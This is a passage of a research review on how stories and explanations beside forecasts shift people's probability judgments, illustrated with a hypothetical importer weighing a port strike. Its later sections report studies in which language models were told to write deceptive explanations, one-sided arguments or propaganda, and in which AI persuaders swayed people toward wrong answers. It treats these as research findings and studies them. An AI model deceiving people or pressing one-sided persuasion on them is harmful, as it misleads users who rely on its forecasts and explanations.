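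The results look better when forecasters start from a model's number. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım Yazal and Gonul (2013) gave people past data and a model's forecast, with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, a set of conference slides by Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020), reports that people given scenarios made smaller adjustments to the model's forecasts.

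This is closer to the importer's position, because she too gets a number with her story. But staying near the number helps only if the number is better than her own judgment, and the size of an adjustment doesn't show whether it is. The slides are also not fully reliable. According to them, the 2019 demand experiment reduced overconfidence, but the paper reported no such effect.

Scenarios may be more useful for choosing a plan than for predicting a number. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. Those who worked with scenarios chose strategies that would do well across the full range of possible conditions more often than those who worked with forecasts. An importer might book some space through another port because the plan works tolerably with or without a strike, while still putting the chance of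 a strike at 30%. That would be a sensible use of a story, but a test that measured only her probability estimate would not detect it.

### What people remember a day later

All these experiments measured judgments soon after people had read the material, but a manager may act on a forecast a week after reading it. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) asked 985 people online for the probability that a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. With no information about the product, the right answer was 50%. For one product, participants then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a story, which gave one reviewer's verdict and several sentences about the experience, with details such as stale fish and a rude waiter. They answered immediately and again a day later.

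| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from 50%, immediately (points) | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Average shift from 50%, one day later (points) | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| People who remembered the type of information and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

At first, the statistics and the stories both moved people by roughly the right amount. Someone who correctly weighed the number of reviews behind each, ignoring the descriptions, would have moved 22.0 points for the statistics and 18.7 for the stories. After a day, the statistics had lost 73% of their effect and the stories about a third. The stories gained too much influence later because people forgot more of the statistics, which were the better evidence.

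Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to interference between similar memories. People easily confuse one set of review counts with another, but a story about a rude waiter is distinctive. In further experiments, the gap between stories and statistics grew when people had to track more products, and stories faded faster when they resembled one another. Someone who reads dozens of similar forecast rationales may therefore remember none of them especially well.

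The participants saw a statistic and a story about different products, whereas the importer reads one document that gives a strike a 30% chance and describes how it would start. The story could replace the number in her memory or help her remember it. One follow-up experiment gives some support to the second possibility. When the researchers asked people to imagine a typical review while reading a statistic, the statistic's effect was no larger at first but was larger the next day. In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the three economists advise anyone presenting statistics to add anecdotes consistent with them. A 30% forecast is hard to illustrate this way because a story about a strike matches only three of every ten cases.

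## Why would a story raise a probability and crowd out alternatives?

Psychologists have proposed three main mechanisms for the explanation effect. After explaining why a strike might happen, the importer may recall reasons for a strike more easily, keep reasoning as if it had happened, or judge it likely because it is easy to imagine. Any of these could raise her estimate, but which stories would raise it and what she would overlook depend on the mechanism.

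### Reasons that come easily to mind

People who use the availability heuristic judge an event likely if examples of it come to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman described the heuristic in 1973, and Hirt and Markman called it the dominant explanation of the effect in 1995.

The heuristic usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did. Diseases actually killed about 15 times as many, but two American newspapers had published more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Across 41 causes of death, people's estimates closely followed newspaper coverage even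 after the researchers allowed for the true death tolls, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. Public opinion may also influence what newspapers print, so the coverage need not have caused the errors.

Writing an explanation of why a strike might happen could mislead someone in a similar way. Going over the reasons for a strike makes them easier to recall. When she then estimates the probability, she thinks of those reasons first and is slow to think of reasons to expect a settlement, or doesn't think of them at all. She relies on what she has recalled and doesn't allow for having just rehearsed one side.

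If the effect works like this, a list of reasons for a strike should raise her estimate as much as a narrative does, provided she remembers it equally well. Even a rationale arguing that a strike is unlikely could raise her estimate, because it makes her think about one. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem riskier whatever the evidence shows. Their example is genetic engineering in the 1970s. Scientists drew attention to a remote risk of contamination by new organisms and soon regretted it, as the public debate turned to ever scarier scenarios. But people may also have worried more because they learned that scientists were concerned.

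### Supposing that it happened

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and put more weight on what people do while explaining. To explain a strike, a person has to assume for the moment that it happens. They then check how well a strike accounts for the facts. Koehler argued that this assumption changes how they frame the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further evidence they look for.

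The importer, for example, began by asking how the contract talks would end. Once she supposes there will be a strike, she asks how it would begin, which leaves out the possibility that the old contract is extended. The January vote to authorise a strike then looks like preparation for one, though a union may also hold such a vote to gain leverage in the talks. If she searches for news, she looks up earlier strikes rather than settlements.

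Suppose the union votes to authorise a strike in 58% of the years when a strike happens and in 30% of the years when none does. Dividing 58 by 30 gives the factor of 1.93 that took the forecaster from 18% to 30%. Someone who supposes that a strike will happen can see that the vote would then be likely, which is the 58%, but nothing prompts her to think about how often the union votes this way in years without a strike. If she vaguely assumes that it does so in only 15% of those years, her factor is 3.9 and she arrives at 46%.

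Koriat and colleagues propose a similar process for outcomes that nobody has tried to explain. Naming an outcome draws attention to the features of the situation that fit it, and these differ from one outcome to another. Each outcome therefore seems likely on its own, and people hardly weigh one against the other.

Koehler concluded that any task that makes people treat a claim as true raises their confidence in it. This fits Carroll's election study, in which explaining a victory added nothing to the effect of imagining it. Koehler's conclusion also suggests that "The union calls a strike on 3 April" should raise a reader's estimate more than "a strike is possible if talks fail", because it more strongly invites her to suppose that the strike happens.

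### An easy path to the outcome

Kahneman and Tversky described the simulation heuristic in 1982. According to Hirt and Markman, people who use it judge an outcome by how easily and how often they can construct a scenario that leads to it. The importer starts with the expiring contract, imagines the employers refusing to give up their automated cranes, and reaches a strike in a few easy steps, so a strike feels likely.

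This heuristic most directly explains why people who struggled to imagine an illness with obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. Their answers fit poorly with Koehler's claim that treating something as true is enough to raise confidence in it, because they had also supposed that they were ill.

How easily people can imagine an outcome is a poor measure of its probability, because one easy-to-follow story is enough to make it easy to imagine. The probability of a strike depends on all the ways a strike or a settlement could come about, including the dull and complicated ones.

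The mechanisms are hard to tell apart. Hirt and Markman point out that under both availability and Koehler's account, information that favours the outcome is easier to bring to mind when people judge how likely it is. Both therefore lead to the same rise in probability. To separate them, researchers would also have to ask readers other questions, such as which reasons they can recall, what they think the January vote meant, and how hard they found it to picture the events.

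### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a formula for how people turn their sense of the evidence into a probability, whichever mechanism has shaped that sense. Someone comparing outcome A with outcome B judges that

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is how strong the evidence for each outcome seems to her.

Suppose the importer's support is 3 for a strike and 4 for "anything else". She puts the probability of a strike at 3/7, or 43%. If a story raises her support for a strike from 3 to 5, that probability rises to 5/9, or 56%. The case for everything else seems as strong to her as before, but its probability falls from 57% to 44%.

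She would also reach 56% if the story added no support for a strike but made her think less about the alternatives, cutting their support from 4 to 2.4. We could not tell from her probability alone which of these had happened.

In support theory, two descriptions of the same events can have different support. "Anything else" brings little to mind. If the question instead lists an early deal, an extension of the old contract and a lockout, each with a support of 2, the alternatives have a total support of 6. Without a story, she now puts the probability of a strike at 3/9, or 33%. Tversky and Koehler found that spelling out the focal outcome raises its judged probability and that spelling out the alternative lowers it. A causal story spells out the focal outcome. The formula describes people's judgments but doesn't show whether 33%, 43% or 56% is right.

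Comparing each outcome with a vague "anything else" could also produce totals above 100%, like those of Tetlock's experts. If "anything else" always has a support of 4, the importer gives a strike 43% and each of the three other outcomes 2/6, or 33%, for a total of 143%. Tversky and Koehler report that the excess grows when the evidence is compatible with the different outcomes, as much of the evidence in a contract dispute is.

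When a question names an outcome, people might take that as a hint that the outcome is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A phone number gives no hint about family size, yet the estimates across the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

### Causes missing from a diagram

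A story in which a strike starts over automated cranes leaves out strikes that start over pay. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice such omissions in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, and theirs showed why a car might not start. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch and how many from "all other problems". Some students saw all six named branches and others saw only three. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

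| Cause of the failure | Full tree | Tree with three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

Students who saw the shortened tree put 14.0% under "all other problems", although 46.8% would have been consistent with the answers of students who saw the full tree. They assigned most of the difference to the causes they could see. Another group, who saw only the starting system, the ignition and mischief, put 22.7% under "all other problems", where 61.1% would have been consistent.

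Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did somewhat better than the students. Those who saw the shortened tree put 21.5% under "all other problems", but they needed to put 44.1% there to match the mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems harsh, since the mechanics made 41% of the necessary increase and the students made only 16%. However, the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

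Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch of the tree more important when it appeared as two branches, as support theory would later predict. Adding detail had little effect, so a long rationale may not be more misleading than a short one.

People may neglect causes missing from a fault-tree diagram because they don't think of them, are unsure which category a cause belongs in, or trust the diagram to be complete. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees?* They concluded that availability, or how easily causes come to mind, was a broad threat to people's estimates and that uncertainty about categories could add to it.

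In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree, which left out some of the causes, also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start.

### When a weak reason lowers the estimate

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011), in *When good evidence goes bad*, produced a similar drop by adding one supportive sentence. Brown University (2011) gives an example in which people judged how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Some first read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buyers. They gave lower estimates than people who had not read about the credit, although others who saw only that sentence rated it as evidence in favour.

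The effect also changed people's choices about money. In two of the five experiments, participants chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $30 if a predicted event happened. The bet has the higher average payout when the event's probability is above one third. People who read about an endorsement for one Republican candidate were less willing to bet that the party would win the House of Representatives in 2010.

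Fernbach and colleagues argue that people think forward from the cause they have just read about and neglect the others. Suppose the usual causes give a 30% chance of a strike at Port Ellery, and an angry speech by the union's leader would give a 5% chance on its own. If the causes act independently, the chance of a strike after the speech is 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 33.5%. An importer who considers only the speech could easily put the chance at 10%.

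Poor recall can't fully explain this neglect. In *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, Fernbach and Rehder taught people about invented categories, including a type of star in which high density caused a large number of planets. In one version, high density had this effect 40% of the time, and in stars without high density, other causes produced many planets 75% of the time. A dense star therefore had a 1 − 0.60 × 0.25 = 85% chance of having many planets. People tended to ignore the other causes even when they could see a diagram of the causal links. In a later experiment, they came close to the right answers when the researchers told them whether the other causes were present.

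Lowering an estimate after reading weak evidence can also be sensible. If an advocate offers only a weak argument, she probably has no strong one. Readers made this point in an online discussion of the paper, and one added that the tax credit was evidence of only token support in Congress. Fernbach and colleagues reported that their second experiment ruled out the idea that people inferred there was no stronger evidence.

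*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) found that such inferences do matter when people know a speaker wants to persuade them. Its 723 participants judged whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks showed them one, and would win if they answered "longer". A 6-inch stick was weak evidence for "longer". Other participants saw the mirror image, with a contestant who wanted "shorter".

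About two thirds of the participants had said beforehand that a contestant would show the strongest evidence available. Weak evidence moved them away from the contestant's side, to an average answer of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Participants who had expected less than the strongest evidence averaged 50.1. The first group reasoned well, because if the longest of the five sticks is 6 inches, the average length is probably about 4 inches. However, the researchers did not assign these expectations, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may also neglect other causes.

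The importer should therefore lower her estimate after reading about the speech if the rationale presents the best case for a strike and contains nothing else, because this shows that the case is weak. She has no such reason to lower it if the writer chose the speech from among many reasons.

A story about what might cause a strike can make the strike seem more likely if readers stop considering other outcomes, or less likely if they stop considering other causes. If Fernbach and colleagues are right, the net effect depends largely on whether the story's cause is more convincing than the reasons readers would have thought of themselves.

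### From writing a story to reading one

Participants in the fault-tree and weak-evidence experiments were reading rather than producing their own explanations, so those findings apply most directly to the importer. Availability should also affect readers, because they too have just gone over the reasons. The effect may be weaker for them, since Tešić and Hahn (2023) note in their review of earlier work, in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, that people learn more from explanations they produce themselves.

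Koehler's mechanism should also apply to readers who go along with the story. Following a narrative usually means supposing for a while that its events happen, but someone who reads a rationale to find its mistakes can keep asking whether the events would happen at all. The same text could therefore raise one reader's estimate and leave another's unchanged.

Because of the simulation heuristic, a ready-made story could mislead a reader more than one she wrote herself. If she gets stuck while writing, she may lower her estimate of the outcome's probability, but she doesn't encounter that difficulty when she reads a finished story. A language model can use the same facts to write one plausible story that ends in a strike and another that ends in a settlement, so how smoothly either story reads is little guide to which outcome is more probable.

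An explanation can also sway readers by affecting how reliable they think its author is. Across five experiments, Tešić and Hahn found that explaining a claim raised people's confidence in it and affected how reliable they thought the explainer was. This perceived reliability accounted for part of the rise in confidence. In the last experiment, the explanation made more difference when the explainer's reliability was low.

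Those participants read claims presented as true, whereas the importer reads that a strike has a 30% chance. If the rationale makes her trust the forecaster more, it should move her estimate towards 30%, whether it started higher or lower. A vivid and convincing account of how a strike could happen should raise her estimate. For a reader who starts at 50%, greater trust should therefore lower the estimate while the story raises it, so an experiment with such readers could help to separate the two effects.

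## Do explanations written by language models move people's judgments?

In most experiments on the explanation effect, the participants or the researchers supplied the explanation. A language model can supply one for almost any outcome on request. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026) tested whether model-written arguments change people's minds about everyday situations, where people can judge what is likely without an expert.

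### Arguments about everyday situations

Palta and colleagues took 100 questions from two common-sense tests for AI systems, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. For each question they kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, which made 200 question-answer pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote up to two sentences arguing for each answer and up to two against it. They told it to defend its side "no matter what" and to be as creative as it needed to be. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that it is a quiet, private space, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs.

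American online workers rated each answer as impossible (1), technically possible (2), plausible (3), likely (4) or very likely (5). Each answer received five ratings with the argument for it, five with the argument against it and five with both. The ratings without any argument came from a study that some of the same researchers published in 2024.

| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
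|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, social questions | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Correct, general knowledge | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Wrong, social questions | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Wrong, general knowledge | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating by an average of 0.94 points on the social questions and 0.76 on the general ones. Arguments in favour raised ratings of wrong answers by about 0.45 points but lowered ratings of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points respectively, so on average they had almost no effect.

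People who saw both arguments gave ratings about halfway between those of people who saw only the argument for and people who saw only the argument against. Because the arguments against had the larger effect, seeing both lowered the average rating by about 0.4 points compared with seeing neither. Nearly all of that drop was in the ratings of correct answers.

Oddly, an argument for a correct answer can make it seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. People expect a speaker to say as much as the situation requires and no more, so when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, listeners may infer that it is merely plausible rather than obvious. In one question, a teacher at an upright piano explains a song to students, and people rated how plausible it was that this happened in a music room. Their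 average rating fell by a full point after they read that a music room was plausible because schools usually keep their pianos there. The drop also resembles the weak-evidence effect, in which a weak reason to believe something lowers people's estimate of how likely it is.

The rating scale may also have contributed. Its midpoint, 3, was labelled "plausible", a word that GPT-4o's supporting arguments often used. Raters influenced by that word would have moved their ratings of both correct and wrong answers closer to 3, lowering the former and raising the latter, and the ratings did shift this way.

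### From plausibility ratings to probabilities

The ratings can't be converted to probabilities. A rise of 0.45 points moves a wrong answer almost halfway from "technically possible" to "plausible", but one person may use "plausible" for a 10% chance and another for 50%. The raters also saw no forecast, whereas the importer at Port Ellery has the forecaster's 30%, which might keep her estimate from changing when she reads an argument for a strike.

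Another weakness is that the study compares new ratings with ratings from 2024. If the earlier raters used the ends of the scale more freely, ratings would appear to fall for correct answers and rise for wrong ones even if the supporting arguments had no effect. The comparison between supporting and opposing arguments avoids this problem because both sets of ratings were new, and it is the study's best evidence that the arguments moved people. The average rating was 1.05 points higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one on the social questions, and 0.77 points higher on the general ones.

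It is also evidence of distortion, for the same reason as in the firefighter experiments. GPT-4o argued both for and against every answer, and two different ratings of the same answer can't both be right.

With only five ratings per answer, the results for single answers are unreliable. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of 0.63, so the one-point fall for the music room could easily be due to chance. Averaging over 50 answers reduces the standard error to about 0.09, so chance is unlikely to explain a change of 0.45. However, averaging would not remove a consistent difference between the 2024 raters and the new ones.

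Palta and colleagues gave the same task to 17 language models. Arguments against an answer lowered its average rating by about 1.2 points among OpenAI's models and 0.8 among the others. Arguments in favour raised it by about 0.6 in both groups. An importer who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's rationale may therefore get a judgment swayed by that rationale.

Unlike people, the models rated correct answers higher after a supporting argument, by 0.25 to 0.42 points. The same models gave the ratings with and without arguments, so a change of raters could not affect the comparison. This is a reason to suspect that the fall among people came partly from the comparison with 2024. Another possible explanation is that people draw conversational inferences that models don't.

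### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 American participants each read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, with an explanation of each, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by now. The researchers could also calculate the probability that each model assigned to its own answer, which participants didn't see.

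People were generally too confident in the answers to the exam questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the uncertainty in those probabilities.

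In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. A third set of responses gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident after a short explanation than after none, and more confident still after a long one, but long explanations made them no better at spotting which answers were right. Each question appeared about equally often with each kind of response, so question difficulty can't account for the difference.

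This is clearly distortion, because explaining the same answer at greater length doesn't make it more likely to be correct. In Palta's study, by contrast, an argument's length had almost no relation to how far it moved people's judgments. But every argument there had at most two sentences, so length could not vary enough to matter much.

A long rationale might make the importer at Port Ellery trust the 30% forecast more, which would help her if the forecast is good and hurt her if it is bad. It could also make her more confident in the 30% figure than she should be.

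Developers train language models partly on people's choices between alternative responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may learn from this to be overly convincing. They also suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it tends to produce text that makes the answer look right. If so, a rationale that a model writes after choosing its number would deserve more suspicion than the reasoning that led to the number.

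Wording also affected people's confidence, which fell with "I am not sure" and rose with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues found that people's estimates were better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, in cases where the wording happened to match the model's own probability. They selected these cases after collecting the data, so they did not test a system that matched its wording to its confidence for live users.

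### The same verdict with and without reasons

Participants in that study judged from the model's words alone, whereas readers of forecasts get a verdict as well as reasons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts given with and without reasons. The 589 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others saw the label followed by "because" and an explanation from GPT-3, an early language model.

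Some of the feedback was wrong. The researchers had asked GPT-3 to explain why true statements were false and why false statements were true, and they call these explanations deceptive. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it further.

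The label therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the effect for false headlines. If the same holds for forecasts, the importer's estimate would depend mainly on the number and less on the story. But an explanation could matter more alongside "This is true", which leaves the reader to guess how sure the system is, than alongside a forecast of 30%, which already shows how likely the forecaster thinks a strike is.

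The additional 0.32 points took people further from the truth, but these readers weren't necessarily careless. Someone who only half trusts a label can reasonably give it more weight after reading specific claims that support it, and they had no way to look the claims up. The experiment measures how far false reasons can mislead people, but the story of a strike at Port Ellery could mislead them even if every statement in it is true.

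Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. The difference may simply arise because people who already suspect that a headline is false can change their ratings much more when an AI system disagrees with them than when it agrees.

Readers' belief ratings for false headlines were 0.35 points lower when the explanation didn't logically support its label than when it did. The difference for true headlines was similar, at 0.31 points, but not statistically significant. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less affected by deceptive explanations. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

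The researchers used GPT-3 to generate five honest and five deceptive explanations for each headline, then filtered them for relevance and repetition, so typical GPT-3 text might have been less convincing. Models have improved so much since then that the ones writing forecasts today probably don't need such filtering.

### Persuasion by conversation

Studies of persuasion have used newer models and far more people, and one of them included forecasting questions. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans for a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. At least three questions were about events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer then than on the day of the quiz. Many quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant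 who could earn a bonus for success. For each question, the researchers randomly chose which answer the persuader should argue for.

Claude persuaded people to choose its assigned answer more often than the human persuaders did, whether that answer was right or wrong. This raised people's accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. The overall result combines forecasts, trivia and questions that included a made-up answer. Participants chose between two answers, so even for the forecasts the result doesn't show how many percentage points an argument adds to an estimate.

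Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with tougher human opponents across 18,978 conversations. In the three studies of attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a non-political chat. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research.

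Hackenburg and colleagues then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, an increase that could be due to chance, and was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's.

The AI normally replied at once, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar pace and length, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

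This is good evidence that quantity matters, but not that the number of claims causes the effect. The limits changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, and no experiment varied the number of claims alone. Even if the number of claims is the cause, it could work in different ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which is the only one of these that would clearly be an error.

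People were also bad at noticing false claims. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and persuaders who made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to seem dishonest. False claims in a long rationale with hundreds of sources could also go unnoticed, since few readers will check the sources.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

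In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to a persuasive AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. Telling the AI to concentrate on information about the issue increased its effect on their attitudes but not on their behaviour. A rationale full of facts might therefore raise the importer's stated estimate of the chance of a strike without making her more likely to book space through another port.

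### Why a paragraph beside a number is different

In a conversation, a persuader can answer the doubts that the other person raises. A printed rationale is the same for every reader, so if the importer thinks the union is bluffing and the text doesn't mention bluffing, her objection goes unanswered.

Conversations also hold people's attention for longer than a paragraph does. Those in the attitude studies typically lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges, so at the AI's usual length participants would have read well over 1,500 words. They were paid to take part, whereas an importer can skim a paragraph in seconds or skip it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

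Simon describes an earlier British study in which conversations with AI shifted political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale and were 41% to 52% more effective than single messages. This implies that a single message would shift attitudes by about 7 points. A paragraph can therefore be quite persuasive on its own, at least when it is written to persuade and the subject is politics.

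The AI in these studies tried to move people as far as possible in one direction, and there is no correct level of agreement with a policy for them to overshoot. A forecast's rationale is usually meant to support a specific probability, such as 30%. Readers can use that number to judge how far to shift their view, but they could still overshoot it.

The difference shrinks if the importer can question the system that made the forecast. She might ask how a strike could start, what the union would do next, and which terminals would close first. Even if every answer were accurate and none were meant to persuade her, she would have read a lot about a strike and almost nothing about a settlement.

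## Do such explanations make people's predictions better or worse?

Palta and colleagues showed that model-written arguments change how plausible people find an answer, but they did not show whether people end up closer to the truth. If an AI system forecasts better than the importer does, a story that persuades her to follow its forecast may improve her predictions even if the story is weak. To find out, researchers have to score people's answers against the truth, with and without the explanation.

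The result depends on reliance, or how often a person follows an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. A person who follows 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones scores 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 40% = 71.5%. If explanations raise both rates by 5 points, she scores 73.5%. If they raise her reliance on right answers by 5 points and on wrong answers by 12, she scores 71.4%, slightly less than without explanations.

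### Predicting incomes and exam results

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested 320 people on two kinds of prediction. Half read a table of facts about an American, such as age, job and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $108,000 a year. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about two thirds of the time for the students and nearly three quarters of the time for the incomes.

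A quarter of the participants saw the prediction alone. The rest also read GPT-4o's explanation of it, written in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or a style for which the researchers requested "propaganda and logical fallacies". In the third style, GPT-4o described one woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), but reliance on the AI did (p = 0.03). People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03), by about 0.45 standard deviations as estimated from the test result. People who read persuasive explanations also followed it more often, by about 0.37 standard deviations, but this difference was not significant (p just under 0.09). Reliance was lower with the propaganda, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

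The plainest explanations raised reliance most clearly, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that reliance would rise, and accuracy fall, as the explanations became more persuasive. An ordinary forecast rationale is more like a plain explanation than like propaganda, so a forecaster could increase the importer's reliance without trying to persuade her.

An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggests why the extra reliance did not improve accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could sometimes spot its mistakes. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. In a second unplanned analysis, people beat the AI's accuracy less often if they read explanations in the persuasive style (22.5%) or propaganda (23.8%) than if they saw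 the prediction alone (30.0%) or read neutral explanations (31.2%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. If explanations raised reliance on right and wrong predictions by 5 points each, accuracy would rise by only about 2 points. With 80 people per group and 20 questions per person, chance could easily hide a gain of that size.

Experiments on other decisions have found a similar pattern. In one, described in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, people screened real entries to a competition for socially useful projects, run through MIT Solve. They made better decisions with a bare AI recommendation than alone. Adding a narrative explanation made them more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions further. *From Text to Trust* (2025) also found no significant improvement when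 a language model explained how each feature of a case might have contributed to an AI's recommendation.

In medicine, explanations have both helped and harmed. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with an AI's advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so explanations would have to lower accuracy by more than 17 points in the other 27% to make the students less accurate overall. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that in a study of skin lesions with primary care doctors and lay people, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction could do more harm than good in some situations.

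An explanation that makes people rely more on all of an AI's answers can therefore still help someone who trusts a good AI too little. It is most dangerous when the AI is wrong and the reader would have noticed without the explanation.

### Where explanations helped

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Each question presents a short argument or statement and asks, for example, which option most closely parallels it. They chose the questions so that the AI got six right and four wrong.

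Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, less than the 60% they would have scored by copying every answer. Students who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5% right. They can't have reached that score by trusting the AI more, because even if they accepted all six of its right answers (60%), they must also have answered correctly at least 31% of the time when it was wrong (12.5 ÷ 40).

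Cohen and colleagues found that students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were both the most likely to agree with the AI when it was right and the most likely to answer correctly when it was wrong. These explanations helped more than those written by human experts. They also helped more than the AI's stated probabilities, which were often very high even for wrong answers, because readers can find mistakes in a written explanation that they would miss if they saw only a high probability.

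The format of the explanations may have helped. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two on each of the four answer choices, describing what the choice said and how it related to the argument. This is closer to a comparison of alternatives than to a story about one outcome. A student who saw that the explanation for the AI's preferred choice was weaker than the explanation for another could use that to question the AI's answer.

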